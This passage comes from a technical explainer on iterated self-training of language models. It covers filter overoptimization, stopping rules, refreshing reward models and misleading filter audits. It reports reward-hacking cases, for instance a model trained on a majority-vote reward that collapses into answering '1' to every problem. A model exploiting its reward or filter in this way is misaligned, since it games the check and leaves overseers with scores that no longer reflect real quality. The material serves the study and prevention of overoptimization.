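Scoring responses to held-out prompts with the same filter helps distinguish overfitting from overoptimization. A model that has only memorized solutions to its training problems scores higher only on those problems, while one with an exploit that works on any prompt also scores higher on held-out prompts.

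Training repeatedly on the same texts can cause damage that appears only after further training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each, with the same number of updates. Both then solved about 95% of held-out problems. After one pass of ordinary instruction tuning, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at 94.8%. Two harsher kinds of later training reduced the first copy's score to 59.3% and 22.5% and left the second's almost unchanged.

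A third copy was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time, and it was unharmed, so the damage came from repeating the texts, not from having few problems. Five updates of reasoning training on new problems restored almost all the lost accuracy. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs, but its direction was the same in every run and model that Sheikh tested.

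A loop that keeps accepted outputs from earlier rounds may train on the same text in every round, which risks producing a model that loses accuracy when it is later fine-tuned on something else. To reduce this risk, a developer can keep several accepted answers per prompt and use a different one each round. Accuracy at the end of training doesn't reveal the problem, so the developer can also briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated data and measure its accuracy again. This check matters most for a model that will be trained further, such as an assistant that still has to go through preference training.

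A loss of diversity can go unnoticed because single-attempt accuracy may still be rising. In *Progress or Regress?*, three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained repeatedly on their own answers to questions with known solutions. Accuracy generally rose, then leveled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. All three measures of diversity fell in Mistral-7B, the model the researchers examined more closely. The paper calls this combination of higher scores and lost abilities "self-improvement reversal".

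They also found that, given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all the test problems that it had initially failed and later models had solved. They concluded that training had mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. The evidence is weak for one of their four datasets, whose questions offer five options, since 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The trade-off also isn't inevitable, since the PaLM 2 model that Singh and colleagues trained had a higher success rate than the base model at every number of attempts they tested.

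An average can also hide losses on hard problems. When Wu and colleagues trained on grade-school mathematics and tested on algebra, two of the three training methods reduced overall accuracy. The third, which used pairs of correct and incorrect answers, raised accuracy but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems. Reporting held-out scores by difficulty would reveal this change.

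### A U-shaped error curve without a filter

Test error can fall and then rise even when the loop has no filter. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyze such a loop in linear regression with more coefficients than training examples. (The final version appeared at ICML 2026 as *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*.) The first model learns from noisy labels. In every later round, the current model labels a new set of inputs, and the next model fits those labels exactly with the smallest possible coefficients.

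When there are fewer examples than coefficients, the new inputs cover only some directions in the space of coefficients, and the new model loses whatever the old one had learned in the other directions. Noise fades quickly because it is spread over all directions. The true signal fades slowly if it lies in a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because almost any new set of inputs covers that direction.

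In the simplest case, the inputs have variance s in the direction of the signal and 1 in every other direction. Let τ be the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples, minus 1. Each round keeps a fraction s/(s + τ) of the signal and divides the inherited noise error by 1 + τ. The table shows the result for s = 25 and τ = 1 (twice as many coefficients as examples), with the signal coefficient and the label noise both set to 1.

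| Round | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |

The error is lowest after round two and is above its starting value by round five. If the loop continued, the model would eventually lose all of the signal, and the error would reach 25. The rise comes from having too little data in each round, because if each round had at least as many examples as coefficients, refitting would reproduce the same model. A U-shaped error curve in a filtered loop is therefore not enough to show that the model has overoptimized the filter.

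The three researchers also found a U-shaped curve when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with moderate label noise. With more noise, the error kept falling for longer.

Wu and colleagues propose a way to find the best round without a separate validation set. They use the original noisy examples, but the model's errors on these are misleadingly small because the first model partly fitted their noise. Generalized cross-validation is a standard correction for this, based on how strongly the labels influence the fit. Wu and colleagues' version takes the current model's error on each original example and adds a multiple of the first model's error on the same example. The average of the squared sums estimates the test error plus a constant, so they keep the round with the lowest average. They prove that the estimate becomes accurate as the number of examples and the number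 of coefficients grow together.

The method doesn't carry over directly to the assistant. The correction is easy to calculate in linear regression but impractical to calculate for a language model, and the theory doesn't cover filtered labels, which the paper lists as future work. Developers who use filtered self-training still need held-out prompts and an independent check.

### Finding the cause

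When a round looks worse, the developer can run four tests, starting with the cheapest.

The developer should first rescore saved outputs from the best round and the latest round with the independent check, ideally on prompts that weren't in the original comparison. The check must not share the filter's mistakes, or both will give high scores to the same bad answers. If the decline disappears, it was probably due to chance or a change in the raters' standards. If it remains and the filter still scores the new outputs higher, overoptimization is the likely cause. If the filter score has fallen too, the developer should look for a problem in the training.

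The second test is to repeat the round with a stricter filter. The developer starts from the same model and candidates and uses the same number of examples for each prompt, but trains only on outputs that pass a more careful check. If quality recovers, the original filter was letting in harmful examples. The stricter filter has to reject the bad outputs that the old one accepts. Raising the threshold on the same preference model could make things worse, because the highest-scoring outputs may be the ones that exploit it. People can do the stricter filtering if the round is small enough.

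If the stricter filter doesn't help, the developer can retrain the starting model on the data from the declining round. If performance recovers, the damage came from training the same weights repeatedly, for example through forgetting. If the restarted model also declines, the cause is more likely in the data, which may contain the filter's mistakes, too few different problems or too little variety.

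Finally, the developer can compare success within k attempts for the best and latest models. If single-attempt accuracy has fallen but success within 16 attempts has not, the latest model can still produce good answers but does so less often, and a better filter or a little more training may be enough. If success within 16 attempts has fallen too, further rounds from the latest model will have fewer good candidates to select from, so returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer.

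The table gives the typical pattern for each cause. More than one can be at work in the same run.

| Cause | Filter score, training prompts | Filter score, held-out prompts | Independent score | Confirming sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimized filter | Rises | Rises | Level or falls | A stricter filter restores quality |
| Overfitting to few problems | Rises | Level or falls | Level or falls | More varied problems help |
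| Unstable training | Falls | Falls | Falls | Earlier checkpoints are better |
| Lost diversity | Rises | Rises or level | Rises or level | Success within k attempts falls |
| Repeated solutions | Rises or level | Level | Level | Quality falls after brief unrelated training |

### A stopping rule

A simple rule is to replace the best checkpoint only when a new model's independent score beats it by more than two standard errors. After each round, the developer compares the new model with the best checkpoint so far, beginning with the starting model, on the same n held-out prompts. If b prompts went from a bad answer to a good one and c went the other way, the change in score is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. The developer stops after two rounds in a row without a new best and uses the best checkpoint.

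For example, if 40 of 680 prompts improved and 15 got worse, the gain is 3.7 points with a standard error of 1.1, so the new model replaces the old one. In the three-class example, the rule would almost certainly accept rounds one and two, reject rounds three and four, and return the round-two model, which has 93% accuracy, while a developer who followed the pass rate would still be training.

With too few labels, the rule tends to stop training early. If the developer in that example rated only 100 answers per round, using separate prompts each time, the seven-point gain in round two would pass the rule only about 37% of the time. Stopping with the round-one model would lose seven points of accuracy, compared with 46 for continuing to round fifteen. The rule can also miss steady gains of about one point per round, so a developer who expects small gains needs to collect more labels or allow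 more rounds before stopping.

Training results vary with the random seed, and rating more answers doesn't remove that variation. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, trained Qwen3-14B eight times on the same 24 machine-checked plans, changing only the seed. On the same 80 test cases, the trained models produced between 45 and 70 valid plans, compared with 1 for the untrained model. Any of these runs would have shown that training helped, but comparing two single runs could easily be misleading. In an initial comparison, training on plans selected by the external checker produced 102 valid plans out of 160, compared with 69 for training on plans the model selected itself. Over eight more seeds, the advantage was not reliable, and one seed clearly reversed it. When a round's result is close to the cutoff, training it again with another seed may be more useful than collecting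 more ratings.

The developer should fix the prompts, the number of labels and the cutoff before the first round, because they may be tempted to relax the standard after an expensive round. Salas allowed a new round only if the model met a preset criterion on separate test cases, and ended some loops when another round produced no measurable improvement.

The chosen checkpoint's score will usually be somewhat too high, because choosing the best of several noisy results favors lucky ones. If five rounds all had a true accuracy of 90% and the developer measured each on a separate set of 680 prompts, the best would score about 91.3%. A final measurement on prompts not used to choose the checkpoint gives a fairer figure.

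## Refreshing the filter between rounds

A fixed filter repeats its mistakes in every round. Refreshing it means using new outside information, usually people's judgments of the latest model's outputs, to retrain or replace it between rounds. In experiments this has reduced overoptimization without eliminating it, and a badly designed refresh can damage a filter that was working. Some filters update along with the model but receive no outside information, and their mistakes can grow as the model changes.

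### Why labels on the latest outputs help

Suppose a developer trained the assistant's preference model on pairs of the starting model's rewrites. Only 5% of those rewrites contained the soothing stock phrase, so in about 95 of every 1,000 pairs, only one rewrite had it. The preference model learned the phrase's value from those few pairs and got it slightly wrong. After five rounds of soft selection, 69% of rewrites contain the phrase, and about 430 of every 1,000 new pairs differ in it. Labeling new pairs therefore gives the most evidence about habits that have become common, and the filter's mistakes about those habits now do the most harm.

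Waiting too long removes this advantage. Once 99% of rewrites contain the phrase, only about 20 of every 1,000 pairs have one rewrite with it and one without. The developer can avoid this problem by pairing each new rewrite with one from the starting model. Then about 670 of every 1,000 pairs differ when 69% of the new rewrites contain the phrase, and about 940 differ when 99% do.

If the new preference model treats the phrase as neutral, the phrase stops spreading, but soft selection leaves its share at 69%. The share falls only if people dislike the phrase and the new preference model penalizes it. With a penalty of 0.75 points, the share would take another five rounds to get back to 5%. The developer can remove the phrase faster by returning to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the later rounds with the new filter.

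### How much refreshing could gain

In the reinforcement-learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, the gain in true quality is d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They extended it to k rounds with a newly trained reward model in each. A round that covers a distance of d/k gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k such rounds add up to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

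Refreshing therefore adds βd log k to the gain from a run of the same total distance. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, a single reward model gives a gain of 4.2, while four successive models give 7.7. Going from four rounds to sixteen adds another 3.5 but takes twelve more reward models, so the first few refreshes are the most valuable.

The formula assumes that α and β stay constant, meaning that each new reward model is as reliable around the current model as the first was around the starting model, and that quality stays equally easy to improve. It also assumes that the distances d add up from round to round. This is plausible for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, but less so for repeated best-of-n. Five rounds of best-of-4 each cover a distance of 0.8, for a total of 4.0, but the final model is only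 2.4 from the start.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that quality can increase without limit if refreshing is frequent enough. In the example, 10,000 refreshes over the same total distance would raise the gain to 27. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because the original curve should stop being accurate at very short distances. They also note that refreshing leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't recover the part of the gain that selection loses to random noise in the reward model. They did not test the formula and suggested experiments with repeated rounds as future work.

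### Four refreshed rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such experiments over four rounds of reinforcement learning. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion in place of human raters. In each round, the latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons, then optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They tracked gold scores on 2,000 other instructions and ran each setup with eight random seeds, except for one that had four.

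Refreshing the filter clearly helped. In round one, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats and ended below zero. By round four, runs that restarted from the original language model each round kept positive gold scores even at high KL. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed from round to round.

Reward models trained on the pooled comparisons from all rounds did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the newest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds was less effective. Pooling gave the round-four reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of data. But fresh labels also helped on their own. In round four, a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than one trained on 1,000 comparisons in round one.

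In most setups, the gains flattened after three rounds, and in all of them some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also put the reward model's scores and the gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. The distributions moved apart at high KL in every round, including later rounds when the averages were close. A developer who compares only averages could miss a small group of answers that the refreshed filter scores far too high.

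The results also depended heavily on where each round's optimization began. Restarting from the original language model was the most robust choice. When the researchers continued from the latest model, it overoptimized again in round two. Its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, even with a new reward model each round. Runs that chose their comparisons the same way but restarted the language model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the model's answers becoming less varied after prolonged optimization.

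They also tried starting each round with weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. These runs improved steadily on average, but the most badly overoptimized seeds did not recover, and the runs never performed as well as the ones that restarted. A larger reward model helped them considerably, and the researchers suspect that more rounds might close the gap.

Restarting has a stronger effect in these experiments than in a self-training loop. Wolf and colleagues went back to the original language model and optimized it against the new reward model, so the old reward model influenced only which answers the gold model compared. In a self-training loop, restarting the weights doesn't undo earlier selection, so the developer would also have to draw candidates from the starting model again after each refresh.

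A single round needs many more candidates to match several rounds of selection, so the developer may prefer to refresh the filter early and continue from a checkpoint that still has the best score so far on an independent check. The experiments don't rule this out, because the language models that failed to recover had already trained well past their peak. Wolf and colleagues emphasize early stopping for runs that don't restart.

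### When a check on the filter misleads

A developer who wants to save labels might refresh the filter only when it appears to have become unreliable. They could test this by labeling some of the latest outputs as good or bad and measuring how well the filter separates them. However, *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a filter that checks only one of several requirements can appear to get worse on this test because the model has learned to meet that requirement.

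They measure a filter by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. Suppose a good rewrite must be both harmless and helpful, and one filter checks only for harmlessness. Some failures are harmful, while others are harmless but unhelpful. If q is the share of failures that are harmless, then

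AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

A_own is the filter's AUC when the failures are all harmful, and A_cross is its AUC when they are all harmless but unhelpful. A perfect harmlessness filter has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is 0.5, because it gives every harmless rewrite the same score, helpful or not. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2.

If 40% of the starting model's failures are harmless, this perfect filter has an AUC of 0.80. After a few rounds the model rarely writes anything harmful, so perhaps 95% of the remaining failures are harmless. The AUC is then 0.525, close to that of a useless filter, although the filter still makes no mistakes. With the same q, an AUC of 0.525 is compatible with any value of A_own from 0 to 1, so it is almost no evidence of how well the filter detects harm.

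Cieślak and Łubiński observed this decline on grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer had to be correct and appear in a box. Training raised the success rate per attempt from 30% to 65%, while the overall AUC of the filter that checked for the box fell from 0.92 to 0.51. Its AUC against answers without a box hardly changed, from 0.997 to 0.995.

The overall AUC can also be higher for the worse of two filters. In a test on short comments labeled by emotion, a successful comment had to be free of both annoyance and gratitude. A filter trained to detect annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 for annoyance but only 0.442 for overall success. When the researchers added a gratitude score to the filter's output, the AUC for annoyance fell to 0.570, while the overall AUC rose to 0.681. A developer choosing by overall AUC would therefore replace the better annoyance filter with the worse one. The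 researchers picked this pair of emotions after the fact as a case where the effect should be strong, so the result shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is.

Their main experiment shows what happens when a developer acts on the misleading result. Language models from the Llama and Phi families generated designs for processing heart recordings, and each design had to stay within limits on delay, computation and memory. The original filters perfectly recognized designs within the limits. After further training, the language models seldom broke the limits. The researchers then retrained the filters on the new designs in three ways and tested them on designs from the original language models. They used two types of filter, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The table gives each filter's AUC for recognizing designs within the limits.

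| Data used for retraining | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New designs, labeled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New designs, labeled for the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New designs plus original designs, labeled for the limits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

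Labels for overall success did the most damage, because they trained the filters on qualities other than whether a design met the limits. Even correct labels for the limits were not always enough, because the new designs contained few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of the original models' designs prevented the damage in all four cases.

The weaker filters also led to worse choices. Cieślak and Łubiński simulated a rule that retrained a filter on overall success whenever its overall AUC fell by 0.05. The rule retrained all four filters, although none had made a mistake. When the retrained filters helped choose among 16 designs, the share of chosen designs that broke a limit rose from 14.8% to 17.9%, and the success rate fell from 53.0% to 49.1%.

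A developer can avoid the problem by testing each filter on the failures it is supposed to catch and by keeping such failures in its training data. Finding them among the latest outputs may take a lot of labeling. If only 5% of failures are harmful, collecting 50 harmful ones takes about 1,000 labeled failures, so reusing examples from earlier rounds takes less labeling. In the emotion test, a filter trained with only eight annoyed comments had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random comments barely changed it, while adding 80 annoyed ones raised it to 0.606. Retaining old examples may also be part of the reason pooled comparisons worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

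The researchers used only small filters in these experiments and did not retrain any as large as a language model. The formula applies to filters of any size, but only when the filter checks one requirement and the test measures overall success. A preference model that judges overall quality could have a milder version of the same problem. As rewrites improve, the easy comparisons disappear and only close calls remain, so the preference model may agree with raters less often even though it hasn't changed.

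The developer can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of labeled comparisons from earlier rounds and testing both the old and the new preference model on them. The new model should replace the old one only if it does better on fresh comparisons and no worse on the saved ones.

### Voting filters that collapse

New human labels are expensive, so some developers get the filter's new information from the model being trained. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with a majority vote in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. For each mathematics problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 32 solutions. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers updated the model by reinforcement learning and took a new vote at every step, without using the true answers.

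When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, its accuracy on three held-out tests at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly double its original level and 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, and by step 1,200 the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer "1". The voting reward and the KL divergence both jumped as accuracy fell.

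The collapse happens because the vote gives all 32 solutions the full reward if they agree, even on a wrong answer. While the model is still solving the problems, agreement is a useful sign of correctness, and learning to give the majority answer more often raises accuracy. But a model that always answers "1" also earns the full reward, without solving anything. Training can lead to this shortcut because the filter changes with the model and rewards whichever answer the model currently gives most often.

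Shafayat and colleagues removed this feedback by having the original model vote once on every problem and using those answers as labels throughout training. Training then remained stable and reached about the same accuracy. Answering "1" everywhere no longer worked, because it earned a reward only where the original vote had been "1". Some of the original votes were wrong, but those mistakes stayed the same as the model trained. A fixed filter can therefore be safer than one that changes without new information.

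Two other remedies also worked. One was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so a labeled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to choose a good stopping point. The other was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers identified without answers by measuring how often the original model's solutions agreed. This prevented collapse for three full passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of training with true answers on the full set. The voting reward soon approached its maximum on the easy problems, so the model had little left to gain from the shortcut. The researchers note that collapse might still occur with longer training.

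The difficulty of the data mattered in other experiments too. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, training on answers chosen by voting worked as well as training on true answers at first, and accuracy fell only after more than two passes through the data. A 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on the easier set.

### Models that grade themselves

For open-ended tasks, the model can grade its own answers. In a self-rewarding loop, the model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them against written criteria. Training then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely than the lowest-scoring one, and the updated model does the grading in the next round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this loop and several variations on Llama 3.1-8B. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to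 an earlier GPT-4 model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 instructions.

| Training method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the answer with the best self-given score | 6.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Self-rewarding, with best and worst answers | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Self-rewarding, with worst answers also drawn from the starting model | 6.0% | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |

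The first method is closest to the assistant's loop, and it gained the least. Its win rate ended slightly below its starting point, although the changes are small enough to be partly chance. On a second benchmark, its average score rose from 4.81 to 5.08 in round one, then dropped to 4.48 by round four.

Training on both good and bad answers worked much better, but the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, as scored by an outside judge, shrank by a factor of nine over the four rounds. Wang and colleagues explain that the rejected answers improve along with the model, until the model learns very little from the pairs. Also drawing rejected answers from the starting model kept the gap larger. The full version of their method added better answers to choose from, supplied by a temporarily trained successor model, and this raised the win rate to 29.4% in only two rounds.

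Self-grading was not essential to these gains. Replacing the model's own grades with those of a separate 6-billion-parameter judge gave similar results, and a 13-billion-parameter judge gave clearly better ones. The loop did not run long enough to show whether self-grading eventually leads to the kind of collapse that occurred with majority voting. In addition, all of the win rates come from model judges, which may share some of the trained model's preferences.

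Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a simplified self-rewarding loop can recover from a poor starting model, whose influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In their version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. They count a round as a failure if the model gives its favorite answer a probability of one half or less. Success therefore means that the model is confident in its favorite answer, and the proof doesn't show that this answer is good.

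In this simplified loop, a fully optimized round with a KL penalty of 1 squares every probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%. After five rounds, the wrong answer is about 10,000 times as common as the right one. The model is then almost always wrong on that problem, even though the loop meets the theorem's standard for success.

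### Training the filter and the model together

Another approach keeps a separate reward model and retrains it on unlabeled comparisons. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model using the reward model's preferences. They then trained the reward model to prefer the updated language model's answers to its earlier ones, assuming that the new answers were generally better. They discarded pairs in which the existing reward model strongly favored the old answer.

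Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice, updating the reward model once in between. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first round and 54.1% after the second. Three rounds of similar preference training without reward-model updates reached 47.2%. The updated reward model also matched a version of GPT-4o on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

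In the idealized soft-selection loop, however, this procedure would leave the reward model unchanged. Selection multiplies the probability of every output by e^r, where r is its reward. If one of two outputs x and y comes from the new model and the other from the old, the odds that x is the new one are e^(r(x) − r(y)) to 1. A preference model trained to favor new outputs learns the same odds that the old reward model gives. The assistant's stock phrase would get the same undeserved bonus of 0.75 points after every update.

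The gains that Shi and colleagues measured must therefore come from something the idealized loop leaves out. For instance, the reward model may generalize usefully from the new answers. One update is too few to show whether such gains continue or whether the two models eventually reinforce a shared mistake. A developer can use the same pairs of old and new outputs with much less risk by asking people which output is better instead of assuming the new one is.

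### Ensembles and alternating filters

Developers who can't refresh the filter often can average the scores of several filters, which helps when the filters have different errors. If one of five preference models gives the stock phrase a bonus of 0.75 points and the others give it none, the average bonus is 0.15. After five rounds of soft selection, 10% of rewrites contain the phrase, compared with 69% when the biased model is the only filter. If all five models give the same bonus, averaging doesn't reduce it. Gao and colleagues warn that the errors of different reward models are substantially correlated, and preference models trained on the same human labels are especially likely to share errors.

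A more cautious option is to use the lowest score from any filter in the ensemble. An output then scores high only if every filter scores it high, so one filter's mistake can't give it a high score on its own. But one filter can also block good outputs by scoring them too low.

Wolf and colleagues tested both options, using the reward models from successive rounds as the ensemble. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores was no better than using only the newest model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging and taking the lowest score both improved considerably and came close to training one reward model on the pooled comparisons. Averaging the models' weights into a single network avoids the extra computation of running several models, and with the smaller reward models it worked about as well as averaging the scores. All of these ensembles included reward models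 trained on fresh comparisons, so the results don't show how well an ensemble works without a refresh.

The developer can also alternate between filters that disagree. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* proposes choosing one at random for each selection step, which can keep outputs more varied but not necessarily better. Suppose one preference model gives the stock phrase a bonus of 0.75 points and another gives it an equal penalty. If the developer picks one of the two at random for each prompt, the phrase's share rises from 5% to 13% after five rounds and eventually approaches 50%. The phrase spreads because it is rare at first, so selection with the first model adds more of it than selection with the second removes.

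Averaging the two scores would keep the share at 5%. Alternating the filters between rounds would return it to 5% after every second round, because the penalty reverses the previous round's bonus. Choosing a filter at random for each prompt suits a developer who wants to preserve several legitimate styles, while averaging is better for canceling out mistakes.
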